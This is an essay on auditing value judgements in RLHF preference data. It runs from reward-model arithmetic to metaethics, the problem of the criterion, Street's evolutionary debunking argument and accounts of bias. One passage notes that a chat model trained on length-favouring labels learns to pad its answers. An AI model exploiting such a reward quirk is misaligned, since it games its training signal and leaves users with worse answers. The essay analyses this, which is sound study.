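# Auditing value judgements in preference data when no independent standard exists

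## Preference labels, reward models and what an audit would compare them with

A preference label is a person's recorded judgement that one answer from a language model is better than another, or a person's score for a single answer. Companies that build chat models collect these labels from paid raters and users, then train their models to give the kind of answer people preferred. Many of these judgements depend on values, because the rater has to decide which answer is less harmful, fairer, more respectful or better balanced. An auditor who wants to know how many labels are wrong, and in which direction they are biased, would normally compare them with the correct answers. For questions of value, there is no list of correct answers that all sides accept, and it is unclear whether there could be one.

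MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters judged each pair. One of its questions is "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One answer states that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train or correct an animal, and the other lists some acceptable ways. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as an example of one that divided the raters. Suppose that one of the four chose the list.

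### From a label to a reward model

The dataset records a rater's choice as a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. It omits her reasons and usually the strength of her preference. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raters in Anthropic's early work marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each mark to which answer the rater preferred.

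The developers then fit a reward model, which is a language model with an extra layer on top that turns a question and an answer into a single number. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

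Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the answer rejecting physical discipline (A) at 2.0 and the list (B) at 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$ is about 0.77, so the model predicts that about 77 out of 100 raters will choose A. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 12.0 and 10.8 would give the same figure.

The rater in the example chose B, which the model had given a probability of 0.23. Training reduces a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss here is about 1.5, and it would have been about 0.3 if she had chosen A. As the gap between the two scores changes, the loss changes at a rate equal to the probability of the option she rejected, which is 0.77 for her choice of B and would have been 0.23 for A. A surprising label therefore changes the model more than an expected one, whether the rater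 saw something that others missed or made a mistake.

If the other three raters had all chosen A, the gap that best fits the four votes would be $\ln 3$, about 1.1, which reproduces the 75 per cent. But developers often take a majority vote before training and record only that A won. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on all the individual labels. Both kinds of model favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed.

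In the last step, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chat model directly on the pairs. Other language models now also supply some of the labels, though Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest systems.

Nothing in this procedure depends on whether the rater's choice was right. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any general sense; the rater only preferred it to the other answer shown. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the score as standing for whatever aspects of the answer the rater happened to be using. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out three assumptions behind the practice: that each rater has a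 preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal where raters disagree. They argue that on questions of value many raters have no settled preference to capture. But even if all three assumptions held, the reward model would only have learned what raters prefer, and it would still be an open question whether they prefer the right things.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten publicly available reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) as an answer. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. The researchers also found systematically low scores for references to some groups of people, among them "homosexuals",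 "Black people" and "Jews", and suspect that this was a side effect of training against harmful text. Most people would call these low scores an error, but it is harder to say what standard the scores should be compared with.

### Four ways for a label to be wrong

In some fields, labels are easy to check against an independent standard. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) cites a study by Northcutt and colleagues which found that an average of 3.3 per cent of the labels in some of the most common machine-learning datasets were wrong, with rates of up to 10 per cent. Northcutt and colleagues could measure these error rates because a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" is mislabelled regardless of anyone's preferences. Some faults in preference labels are also errors of this kind.

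A rater may mislabel an item by accident. In PRISM, a dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one rater scored the same worthless answer twice, giving it 47 one time and 1 the other. The answer only repeated the user's own words, and the 47 looks like a failure to read it. This kind of slip can be checked against the rater's own judgement, because the rater will retract the label when shown the item again.

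A rater may also hold a false factual belief. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. One example in Zhang and colleagues concerns an algorithm for finding a generator of a group in number theory, and one of the two answers proposes the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes. Mathematics can show that this answer is wrong. Value labels can also depend on false beliefs. The rater who chose the list may think that a smack does a dog no lasting harm, which vets and animal behaviourists can study. If she changes her choice after hearing the evidence, the fault lay in her factual belief rather than her values.

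A rater may also misread the instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Repeating the items will not expose this, because a rater can apply her own reading consistently. The standard here is what the developers meant, and an auditor can ask them. But nobody can follow an instruction to choose the less harmful answer without some view of what counts as harm, so part of what an auditor records as misreading will be moral disagreement. Lambert lists it as an open question whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values.

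The rater may instead have been paying attention, known the relevant facts about dogs and understood the instruction as the developers meant it, and still prefer the list because she thinks a little pain is justified if it produces a well-behaved animal. Her neighbour knows the same facts and thinks it is not justified. If one of them is wrong, the mistake is in the value judgement itself, and there is no agreed standard to check it against. The auditor can bring a personal opinion, a majority vote, a panel of ethicists or a moral theory, but the rater can dispute any of these as readily as the auditor disputes her label. Moral theories also conflict with each other. LaCroix and Luccioni use the familiar case in which a bystander can stop a runaway trolley and save five people only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Some forms of utilitarianism recommend the push, and a Kantian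 forbids it.

Most disagreement between raters has nothing to do with value judgements. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of answer pairs on which raters disagreed by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. The length of the answers played a part in 38 per cent of the cases in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2, a second dataset. Safety refusals, the category that includes the pet question, played a part in 16 per cent of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 cases. Their scheme also has a category for errors (14 and 24 per cent), but it covers faults in the answers, such as invented facts and broken output, and not mistaken moral judgements by raters. Any rater who made such a mistake would be recorded as having a different perspective. This is a sensible way to sort data, but it means that their conclusion that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather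 than raters' errors is not evidence that moral errors are rare.

### What a mistake about values would be

Whether a value label can be wrong at all is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Several rivals of moral realism allow for such errors, though in a different and usually weaker sense than realism does. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore seem too quick to conclude that benchmarking ethics would be impossible if realism were false. They argue that a moral benchmark needs a ground truth, and that without realism there is none.

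For a realist, moral claims report facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If hitting a dog to train it is in fact wrong and the list is therefore the worse answer, the rater's label is wrong, and it would be just as wrong if all four raters had chosen it. Realism gives an auditor a full sense of "wrong" but no method for finding out which labels are wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni observe that anyone who sets up a moral benchmark assumes both that there are moral facts and that we have access to them, and realism covers only the first assumption.

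A constructivist ties moral truth to the attitudes people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned without contradiction and gave each consideration the weight it deserves. On this view, a label is wrong if the rater would withdraw it under those conditions. Auditors can approximate the conditions a little by giving raters more information and more time. But deciding how much weight a consideration deserves is already a value judgement, and without that condition, nothing guarantees that two fully informed and coherent dog owners will agree. Some constructivists accept this and let moral truth vary from person to person. Others try to show that all rational agents would have to converge on the same attitudes.

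If moral truth is relative to a group, a label is wrong when it conflicts with that group's standards. A good survey could establish whether it does, but not which group's standards apply. The roughly 1,000 people who labelled HelpSteer2 all had to be based in the United States, while MultiPref's 189 raters did not. A label might be right by the standards of one pool and wrong by those of the other, and then a merged dataset has no single error rate. LaCroix and Luccioni, who regard values as plainly relative, conclude that researchers should talk about values instead of ethics and say whose values they mean. It is easy to run a survey and leave that qualification out. The Moral Machine Experiment, an online game from MIT, gathered people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and some researchers have treated such dilemmas as a test of whether a machine is ethical.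 *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) grants that someone who denies objective moral facts may take social acceptability as the target, but objects to presenting a sociological fact as an ethical one.

Error theorists think that moral claims purport to state objective facts and that, because there are no such facts, the claims are all false. On this view, if a rater's label means that one answer is morally better, the label is wrong, and so is another rater's label for the other answer. The error rate is 100 per cent whichever answers the raters choose, so an audit of accuracy would reveal nothing, although one could still check whether the labels record what the raters value. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) calls the opposing claim, that some moral statements are true, success theory, and gives two ways to reach it. Either there are objective moral facts, or moral talk never presupposed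 them. An audit of accuracy therefore depends on success theory, but not on the existence of objective moral facts.

Expressivists belong to the family that LaCroix and Luccioni call non-cognitivists. They hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing anything. On a crude version of the view, calling a rater's label wrong amounts to booing it. More careful expressivists add that the rater's attitude can rest on a false belief, clash with her other attitudes, or come from a way of deciding that she herself thinks poor, such as deciding in anger. When she says "I may be wrong about hitting dogs", she allows that she might give up the attitude if her outlook changed in a way she considered an improvement. When an auditor calls her label mistaken, the auditor rejects it, sincerely and for reasons. Expressivists cannot offer a position outside everyone's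 attitudes from which to call it mistaken, and the parties dispute whether an audit needs one.

### Correct, impartial and independent

The complaint that values have no standard can mean that no correct standard exists, that none is impartial between the parties, or that none is independent of the labels. People often treat these as the same claim, but one can easily be true while another is false.

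A coin toss is impartial between owners who smack their dogs and owners who don't, and it doesn't depend on anybody's labels, but it is useless as a guide to which answer is better. An animal-welfare charity's written policy may be exactly right about hitting dogs, but the charity is a party to the dispute. The raters' majority verdict might also be consistently right, but comparing the labels with it could never expose a mistake that most of the raters share.

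An independent standard is a source of correct answers whose authority does not rest on the judgements being audited, or on other judgements open to the same doubt. A panel of moral philosophers who have never seen the labels meets the first condition but may fail the second. If the reason for doubting the raters is that upbringing and gut feeling shaped their moral views, the same reason applies to the philosophers. Audits of values are accused of circularity because the second condition is hard to meet.

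An audit that uses an incorrect standard gives false verdicts. If the standard is not independent, the verdicts may be true, but a match between label and standard is poor evidence that they are. If the standard is not impartial, the losing side may have no reason to accept the outcome. It is hard to deny that impartial standards for values are scarce, but correct ones may not be, since a person can hold a correct view on a matter in which she has a stake.

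There are four views of what an auditor can do without an independent standard. Sceptics hold that any check on value judgements relies on further value judgements, so every audit of values is circular. Others answer that a bias is a fault only when it leads away from the truth, and that the auditor should find out which biases make true judgements more likely. A third group would test value judgements against one another and treat those that fit badly with the rest as the most likely mistakes. A fourth group gives up truth as the target and would have the auditor check labels against an openly stated standard, such as a developer's published guidelines.

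## The case that no audit of values can avoid circularity

Sceptics about auditing values have two arguments, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is that there may be no moral facts for a label to match, or none that anyone can be shown to know. The second is that, even if there are such facts, nobody can check a value judgement without relying on other value judgements.

### Whether there is anything to be accurate about

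LaCroix and Luccioni made the case about facts in a 2022 preprint and published a revised version in 2025. They criticize moral benchmarks, which combine a dataset of moral questions and answers with a rule for scoring models against it. An audit of labels has the same two parts, with the auditor's own answers as the dataset and the share of labels that match them as the score. Objections to moral benchmarks therefore also apply to audits.

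LaCroix and Luccioni ask what a high score would measure. Suppose a carmaker trains and tests a self-driving car on people's answers in the Moral Machine Experiment, gets a high score, and advertises the car as more ethical than a competitor's. The score shows how closely the car's choices match the average opinion of the participants. It shows how ethical those choices are only if moral facts exist and average opinion is a good guide to them. Ethicists disagree about whether there are any moral facts at all. An auditor who compares harm labels with an answer key and reports that 20 per cent are "wrong" makes the same assumptions.

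In the preprint, LaCroix and Luccioni call it incoherent to ask how ethical an algorithm's decisions are. In the published article, they soften the charge, calling the question "question-begging (at best) and incoherent (at worst)". The charge of question-begging is much easier to defend. They only need to point out that an auditor has assumed, without argument, a theory on which moral judgements can be mistaken. To show incoherence, they would have to rule out every such theory, including the non-realist ones.

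LaCroix and Luccioni argue that if there are no moral facts, data can be accurate about preferences or social conventions but not about morality. One might object that accuracy doesn't require the thing in question to exist, since a vision system can learn to tell unicorns from horses and zebras. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that pictures of unicorns do exist, and that people broadly agree on what counts as a unicorn. This seems right as an answer to an auditor who claims to have measured moral error. It doesn't apply to an auditor who claims only to have measured departures from a convention, and LaCroix and Luccioni accept that such a measurement may be possible.

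They also argue that moral benchmarks would fail even if realism were true, because models will face rare situations that no dataset covers. This is a serious problem for predicting a model's behaviour, but it matters less for an audit of labels that raters have already given.

### The problem of the criterion

A convinced realist may be unmoved by all this, but the sceptic has another, much older argument that applies even if realism is true. Sextus Empiricus, whose *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* is one of the main sources for ancient Greek scepticism, discussed cases in which humans and animals perceive the same thing differently. Sankey (2011), in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*, quotes his remark that we humans cannot settle the conflict, since we are party to it and "rather in need of a judge than competent to pass judgement". An auditor with views about hitting dogs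 is in much the same position when judging the rater who preferred the list of acceptable ways to do it.

The auditor could appeal to a criterion, which is a rule for telling which verdict is right. Suppose the rule is that an answer is worse if it recommends pain that training doesn't require. The rater can ask why she should accept it, and Sextus thinks every reply fails. If the auditor assumes the rule, it has no support. If the auditor derives it from a broader principle, such as that suffering is bad unless something outweighs it, the rater can ask why she should accept that principle, and so on without end. The auditor might instead defend the rule by saying it gives the right verdict in clear cases. But this is circular, because it relies on particular value judgements to support the rule that was supposed to decide between them. Sextus recommends suspending judgement. He doesn't infer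 that both verdicts are false, or even that the matter is unknowable.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the problem in the twentieth century. *The Problem of the Criterion*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states its general form as two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? We seem to need an answer to each before we can answer the other. In Michael DePaul's moral version, the questions are which actions are right and what the criteria of right action are.

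A company auditing its raters might start with particular cases. It would write test items whose answers it considers obvious, score its raters on them, and work out general rules from the results. Chisholm called this particularism. Or the company might start with a written definition of harm and derive the answers from it, which he called methodism. Either way, the company hasn't supported its starting point, so it has given a rater who rejects that starting point no reason to accept the results.

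Chisholm thought that sceptics beg the question as well, because they assume that neither question can be answered before the other, which particularists and methodists deny. He preferred particularism, mostly because we do know many things and it allows inquiry to make progress, but he admitted that this was no solution. If he is right, the problem of the criterion shows that an auditor can't refute the sceptic from premises the sceptic accepts, but it doesn't show that the sceptic is correct. The problem also applies to every kind of judgement, including whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, and hardly anyone gives up checking photograph labels because of it. Someone sceptical only about values needs a reason to distrust value judgements that isn't equally a reason to distrust eyesight.

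### Street's demand for an independent reason

Street (2006) gives one such reason in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues that natural selection has had an enormous, though indirect, influence on what people value. Creatures that took kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants. Many judgements are possible, yet people in almost every culture think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a good turn deserves another. She suggests that if we had evolved as lions did, males would often feel called upon to kill the young of other males. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and her argument is conditional on their being roughly true.

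A realist then has to explain how this influence is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, Street says, letting evolution shape our values was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Our values might match the moral truth, but only by luck. The realist could instead say that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths. Street thinks a better scientific explanation is that certain judgements made our ancestors behave in ways that helped them reproduce. Judging that one should feed one's children has that effect whether or not the judgement is true.

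Street considers the objection that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. She replies that reflecting on values always means using some value judgements to assess others. If most of our value judgements were mistaken to begin with, the ones we use to assess the rest are mistaken too. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. An audit of values does the same thing on a larger scale, because the auditor uses their own value judgements to assess the raters'. Both sets of judgements have the same evolutionary history, so the auditor may well notice where a rater's values conflict with one another, but not a mistake that evolution built into both the rater and the auditor.

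Street finds general scepticism about values far-fetched and concludes that realism is false. If moral truth depends on our attitudes, the forces that shaped those attitudes needn't have led us away from it. A sceptic about audits can still use her argument alongside LaCroix and Luccioni's. Either realism is false and the labels have no independent moral facts to match, or it is true and nobody has an independent reason to think their judgements match those facts.

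The argument depends heavily on what counts as an "independent" reason for a belief. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova reconstructs Street's demand as the principle that someone who has no good reason to think a belief is true can't rationally keep it, where a good reason must not presuppose what is in question. Street illustrates this with a belief about which number an American president was. Someone who learned it at school has some reason to think the source aimed at the truth, while someone who got it from a stage hypnotist has none. Derek Parfit, a moral realist, replied to Street that evolution led us to believe that pain is bad, and pain is in fact bad, so evolution led us to a truth. Street calls replies of this type "trivially question-begging". An auditor would make the same move by saying, "My verdicts are reliable, because I reject labels that favour hurting dogs,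 and hurting dogs is wrong."

The blog post *moral lottery* (2011) quotes a passage in which Street compares the realist to someone who insists she has won the New York Lottery, although her only evidence is that she bought a ticket. There are countless coherent systems of values, and each would seem correct to those who held it. The blogger objects that a lottery gives every ticket an equal chance, but we need not give every system of values an equal chance of being true. He thinks it far more likely that pain is bad than that it is good. His objection is a fair answer to the claim that we are probably wrong, but it relies on a value judgement. In the comments, he says he doesn't believe there is any neutral test of moral reliability.

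The post also quotes Parfit's main reply. A whimsical despot might order someone to show that a clock is right without making any assumptions about what time it is. Nobody could do it, and that would not be evidence that the clock is wrong. Vavova adds that Street's demand, applied consistently, would also undermine trust in our senses. If these replies succeed, it is unreasonable to make the demand a condition of holding moral beliefs. But an audit is supposed to produce a finding about the raters, not just leave the auditor's beliefs undisturbed, and one can calculate how far that finding depends on the auditor's assumptions.

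### What an audit of 1,000 labels establishes

An auditor reviews 1,000 labels, each a choice between two answers, and rejects 200 of them. We can assume for now that every item has exactly one correct answer. LaCroix and Luccioni would dispute even this, because trolley cases and other moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answer.

On each of the 200 disputed items, the auditor and the rater gave different answers, so exactly one of them is wrong. On each of the other 800 they gave the same answer, so they are both right or both wrong. Let $x$ be the number of disputed items the auditor gets wrong, and $y$ the number of agreed items that both get wrong. The auditor's errors $A$ and the raters' errors $R$ are then

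$$A = x + y, \qquad R = (200 - x) + y$$

Without assumptions about the auditor, $x$ can be anything from 0 to 200 and $y$ anything from 0 to 800. If the auditor is wrong about every disputed item and right about every agreed one, $x = 200$ and $y = 0$, and the raters have made no errors. If the auditor is right about every disputed item and wrong about every agreed one, $x = 0$ and $y = 800$, and the raters have made 1,000 errors. Every number in between is also possible, so the raters' error rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the same range as before the audit.

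Now assume that the auditor errs on at most 50 items, so that $x + y \le 50$. The raters' errors are lowest when all 50 of the auditor's errors fall on disputed items, which gives $200 - 50 = 150$. They are highest when all 50 fall on agreed items, which gives $200 + 50 = 250$. The raters' error rate must therefore lie between 15 and 25 per cent. Other assumptions give other ranges:

| Most items the auditor gets wrong | Raters' error rate |
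|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 20% |
| 50 | 15% to 25% |
| 100 | 10% to 30% |
| 200 | 0% to 40% |
| no limit | 0% to 100% |

Every row has the same 200 rejections, so the conclusions about the raters differ only because the assumptions about the auditor differ. The raters could do the same calculation in reverse. If they assume that they made at most 50 errors, it follows from the same 200 disagreements that the auditor made between 150 and 250.

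The two assumptions can't both be true. Adding the equations gives $A + R = 200 + 2y$, so the auditor and the raters have made at least 200 errors between them, and at least one side has made 100 or more. This follows without assuming that anyone is reliable, but it doesn't tell a developer which side it is. The developer needs to know that before deciding whether to replace the raters' 200 answers with the auditor's, which would change the number of errors in the dataset from $R$ to $A$. The replacement removes at least 100 errors if the auditor errs on at most 50 items, but adds 200 if the auditor is wrong about all the disputed items.

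The auditor might try to justify the assumption of at most 50 errors by having a second auditor check the first. Suppose the second disagrees with 30 of the first auditor's 1,000 verdicts. By the same arithmetic, the first auditor has made between 10 and 50 errors, provided that the second has made at most 20. The original assumption now has support, but that support depends on a new and stricter assumption about the second auditor, which needs support in turn, as in Sextus's regress.

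The same arithmetic applies to audits of factual labels. Someone auditing breed labels on photographs of dogs also needs a limit on their own errors, but they can support it with pedigree records or a DNA test. A DNA test doesn't depend on how the dog looks, so the labellers would have no reason to think it repeats their visual mistakes. The sceptic claims that no such independent check can exist for value judgements.

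### Ethicists, crowds and stronger models

Auditors who see the difficulty often look for a better judge. The obvious candidate is a panel of ethicists, who know the arguments and are practised at spotting inconsistencies. But the developer first has to decide who belongs on the panel. An essay on the website Syndicate links this puzzle to the problem of the criterion, since it seems we can't identify objective judges without already having some idea of the truths they are better at finding. If the developer chooses ethicists for their sensible verdicts, the developer's own values are the test of what counts as sensible. Choosing them for their degrees and publications avoids this, but these are evidence of learning and skill in argument, and a skilled arguer who starts from a false view about animals will reach false conclusions about them, perhaps more consistently than other people do.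 The panel is useful as a standard only if its members make few moral errors, which is the same assumption that the table lists for the auditor.

It may still be more plausible to assume that ethicists judge values reliably than that the original raters do. Knowing the facts and having heard the objections seem to improve people's judgement. A sceptic can grant that they seem to, and still ask how anyone knows that they make people's values truer as well as more coherent.

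Surveying more people gives a more precise estimate of what people think. With 100 randomly chosen respondents, a survey can easily miss the population's true split by 10 percentage points, and with 10,000 it will rarely miss by more than one. The Moral Machine Experiment had collected nearly 40 million responses by the time it was published, and three of its researchers soon proposed a system for automating ethical decisions by voting. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* reports that they recommended pooling people's opinions even where there are no "ground-truth principles" to go by. But if most people are wrong about a question, a larger survey is more likely to produce the wrong answer. A vote is a good guide to the moral facts only if people are right more often than wrong on the questions asked, which is again an assumption about the reliability of judges.

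The developer might turn instead to a stronger model. A model is called stronger because it does better on tests, and although the answers to mathematics tests don't depend on anybody's values, people have to supply the answers to moral questions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* gives the example of a dataset of ethical dilemmas whose creators said that it lets models learn "basic ethical understanding", although a score on it can only measure how closely a model matches the people who annotated the dilemmas. An auditor who uses a high-scoring model to judge another group of raters therefore has to assume that the annotators were mostly right. The model may also share those raters' blind spots.

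### How far the argument reaches

The sceptic's argument depends on a premise that many philosophers reject: a source of belief can give us knowledge only if we first know that it is reliable. *Epistemic Circularity*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that accepting this premise leads back to the problem of the criterion and threatens to rule out all knowledge, while rejecting it would let people use a source to establish that source's own reliability, which seems too easy. An auditor who rejects the premise can claim to know that some labels are wrong without first proving that auditors are reliable. But the raters can claim to know that the auditor is wrong on the same grounds, so rejecting the premise does little to settle their disagreement.

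Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that all labels are equally good. The range from 0 to 100 per cent describes what the audit has established about the raters, and one figure within it is still the true one. Calling two labels equally good is also a value judgement, so a sceptic who can't tell which of two answers is better has no grounds for saying that neither is better.

The argument also doesn't stop an auditor from finding slips and factual errors. Street accepts that we can test value judgements for consistency with one another and with the non-evaluative facts, and an auditor can do some of this without taking sides on values. Suppose the auditor sends the 200 rejected labels back to their raters. Forty raters see that they misread an answer and withdraw the label. Another 30 relied on a false belief about dogs or medicines, and change their choice when they see the evidence.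 The auditor has then found 70 labels that the raters themselves agree were faulty. Sending back the 800 accepted labels would probably turn up some more, since a careless choice can match the auditor's by chance. The raters who stand by the remaining 130 rejected labels have read the answers properly and know the facts, so the auditor can't call those labels wrong without assuming that the auditor's own values are more accurate.

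## The case for judging biases by whether they lead to truth

One response to the sceptic is that everyone who judges relies on biases, so it is pointless to look for a judge who has none. The auditor should instead find out which biases help people reach the truth. The American philosopher Louise Antony developed this idea for knowledge in general. It works well for eyesight and science, but it is much less clear that it works for values.

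### The bias paradox

Antony was trying to solve a problem in feminist philosophy. From the 1980s, feminist critics argued that nobody has a neutral view of the world, because what people know depends on their circumstances. They accused men who called themselves impartial of bias, saying these men had mistaken their own position for a neutral one. But if everyone is partial, the critics seem to have no grounds for objecting to male partiality in particular. Antony named this the bias paradox in a 1993 essay, "Quine as Feminist", and restated it with her answer in a lecture, *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022).

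Heikes (2004), in *The bias paradox*, argues that the paradox arises for any view that rejects absolute objectivity. An auditor of value labels faces it once they admit to having values of their own. They can either claim an impartiality that nobody has, or admit to a leaning and explain why the raters' leanings are worse than their own.

### Why people need biases

Antony uses "bias" neutrally, for any tendency or inclination. A bent coin is biased, but a stage magician can use one to please an audience. Using it is cheating only when someone bets with it against people who think it is fair.

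People need biases because evidence alone never settles what to believe. Any finite set of data is consistent with infinitely many hypotheses, which philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by evidence. W. V. O. Quine assumed that people do know things and asked how. According to Antony, his answer was that they narrow the hypotheses to a manageable number using assumptions that did not come from the evidence, such as a preference for simplicity. Children master the grammar of their language by about age four, although the speech they have heard would fit many other grammars. Noam Chomsky concluded that they must start with some constraints on what a grammar can be. Antony thinks that someone who got rid of all such biases would know less than the rest of us.

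Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives an example from vision. A shaded circle on a page could be a bump lit from above, a dent lit from below or a flat patch of ink, and all three would send the same light to the eye. People see a bump because their visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption works well for animals that live under the sun, but the opposite one would work better for a deep-sea creature whose light came mostly from cracks in the seabed.

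Machine learning has the same need. Johnson cites the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a learning algorithm can't generalize without an "inductive bias", meaning assumptions that take it beyond its training examples. A reward model trained on thousands of labels about hitting dogs, for example, might have to score an answer about hitting cats. The labels are consistent with treating the two animals alike and with treating them differently, so the score will depend on something other than the labels.

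Antony answers the paradox by arguing that good and bad biases can have the same origin but differ in how they work in the environment where people use them. Her main example is the habit of treating members of a category as though they shared a hidden nature. Children who hear that Rosie "is a carrot-eater" are much more likely to expect carrot-eating from others like her than children who hear only that Rosie eats carrots whenever she can. Adults accept that ticks carry Lyme disease, though only a tiny fraction do, and the belief does little harm. But Antony, following the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, thinks the same habit helps explain why many white Americans formed a low opinion of Muslims in general after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

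If Antony is right, an auditor can't discredit a label just by tracing it to the rater's upbringing or gut feeling. For example, a rater may hate the thought of hitting dogs because she grew up on sentimental films about them. The auditor would judge that feeling by whether people who have it tend to get such questions right. Street could accept this and still ask for a reason to think they get them right.

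### What makes a bias truth-conducive

A bias is truth-conducive only relative to a subject, an environment and an alternative. Let $B$ be the bias, $A$ the way the person would otherwise judge, $S$ the range of questions and $E$ the conditions in which the questions come up. Then $B$ is truth-conducive if

$$P(\text{true judgement} \mid B, S, E) > P(\text{true judgement} \mid A, S, E)$$

Where people give scores instead of verdicts, the equivalent condition is that $B$ produces a smaller average squared error than $A$.

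A preference for longer answers shows why all three matter. Suppose that on questions about history the longer answer is the better one in 65 pairs out of 100. A rater who always picks the longer answer does better than a coin toss, which would be right 50 times, but worse than a careful reader who is right 80 times. The same habit may be useless for yes-or-no questions. The habit can also change the environment. If developers train a chat model on labels that favour length, the model will learn to pad its answers, and the longer answer may soon be the better one in only 45 pairs out of 100.

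A bias that tends to lead to truth can still produce a false judgement. Johnson's shaded circle is flat ink, so everyone who sees a bump is wrong, but nobody would want to lose the bias because of that.

In statistics, we can calculate exactly when a bias helps. Suppose that four raters score the list of ways to discipline a pet for harmfulness, from 0 to 100, and assume, as a realist would, that a true score exists and is 60. Each rater's score is 60 plus an independent random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 20. The average of the four scores is then unbiased, with a mean squared error of $20^2/4 = 100$.

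Now suppose the auditor moves this average halfway towards 50, the middle of the scale. The result will centre on 55, so it is biased by 5 points, but the move also halves the standard deviation of the random error, from 10 to 5. The mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance, is now $5^2 + 5^2 = 50$, half of what it was before the auditor introduced the bias.

If the true score is 90, the same procedure gives a result that centres on 70. The mean squared error is $20^2 + 5^2 = 425$, more than four times that of the plain average. For any true score $\theta$, the error after shrinking is $(\theta - 50)^2/4 + 25$:

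| True score | Error of the plain average | Error after moving halfway to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 60 | 100 | 50 |
| 70 | 100 | 125 |
| 90 | 100 | 425 |

Shrinking helps when the true score lies between about 33 and 67 and does harm outside that range. The auditor therefore needs some information about where the true score lies to know whether the bias helps.

With thousands of items, an auditor can estimate from the scores alone how widely the true scores are spread, by subtracting the variance due to random error from the variance of the averages. This standard method often works well, but it assumes that the raters' errors scatter around the truth. If every true score were 20 points lower and every rater overestimated harm by 20 points, the auditor would see the same numbers. A weather forecaster who predicts rain too often can find the error by comparing the forecasts with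 the weather that follows, but nobody ever gets a separate measurement of how harmful an answer was in the moral sense.

### Kelly on bias as departure from a norm

In his book *Bias* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that bias "involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Public Discourse, 2023). A criminal court, for example, ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. It can fail occasionally because of faulty evidence without being biased, but it is biased if its failures follow from what the judge believes about a racial group. By the same test, a rater who occasionally clicks on the wrong answer is careless, and one who marks down every answer written in dialect is biased.

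On this account, the norm must be genuine, so an accusation of bias is always a criticism. Johnson, who shares Antony's approach, points out that vision scientists describe some biases as good. She adds that some systematic departures from a norm don't seem to be biases at all, such as always pronouncing "Gödel" as "girdle". Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* that many standard cases of bias have little to do with underdetermination. For example, a rater might have all the evidence she needs that an answer is good, but mark it down because it sounds like someone she dislikes.

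The two accounts suggest different orders of work for an auditor. Someone following Antony can describe a leaning first and then ask whether it helps, while someone following Kelly must settle on the right norm before calling anything a bias. The shrunken score of 55 is biased if the norm is to be correct in the long run, but if the norm is to come as close to the truth as possible, the plain average falls short instead, at least when the true score is 60. An auditor who calls some labels "biased" without naming a norm hasn't yet explained what is wrong with them.

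Kelly also argues that whom we call biased depends on what we already believe about the subject. Suppose a large group of raters gives the list an average harm score of 60. Someone who thinks the right score is 40 will conclude that the group exaggerates harm by 20 points, while someone who thinks it is 80 will conclude that the group underestimates harm by 20 points, even though the two agree about everything the raters did. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, notes that philosophers are divided over whether to lose confidence when an equally informed person disagrees with them, but that both camps consider attributing a bias to the other person an important way to respond.

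Auditors also learn very little by examining their own thinking and finding no prejudice. As Johnson explains Kelly's view, people check everyone's thinking against their own norms, and naturally find that their own thinking conforms and other people's doesn't.

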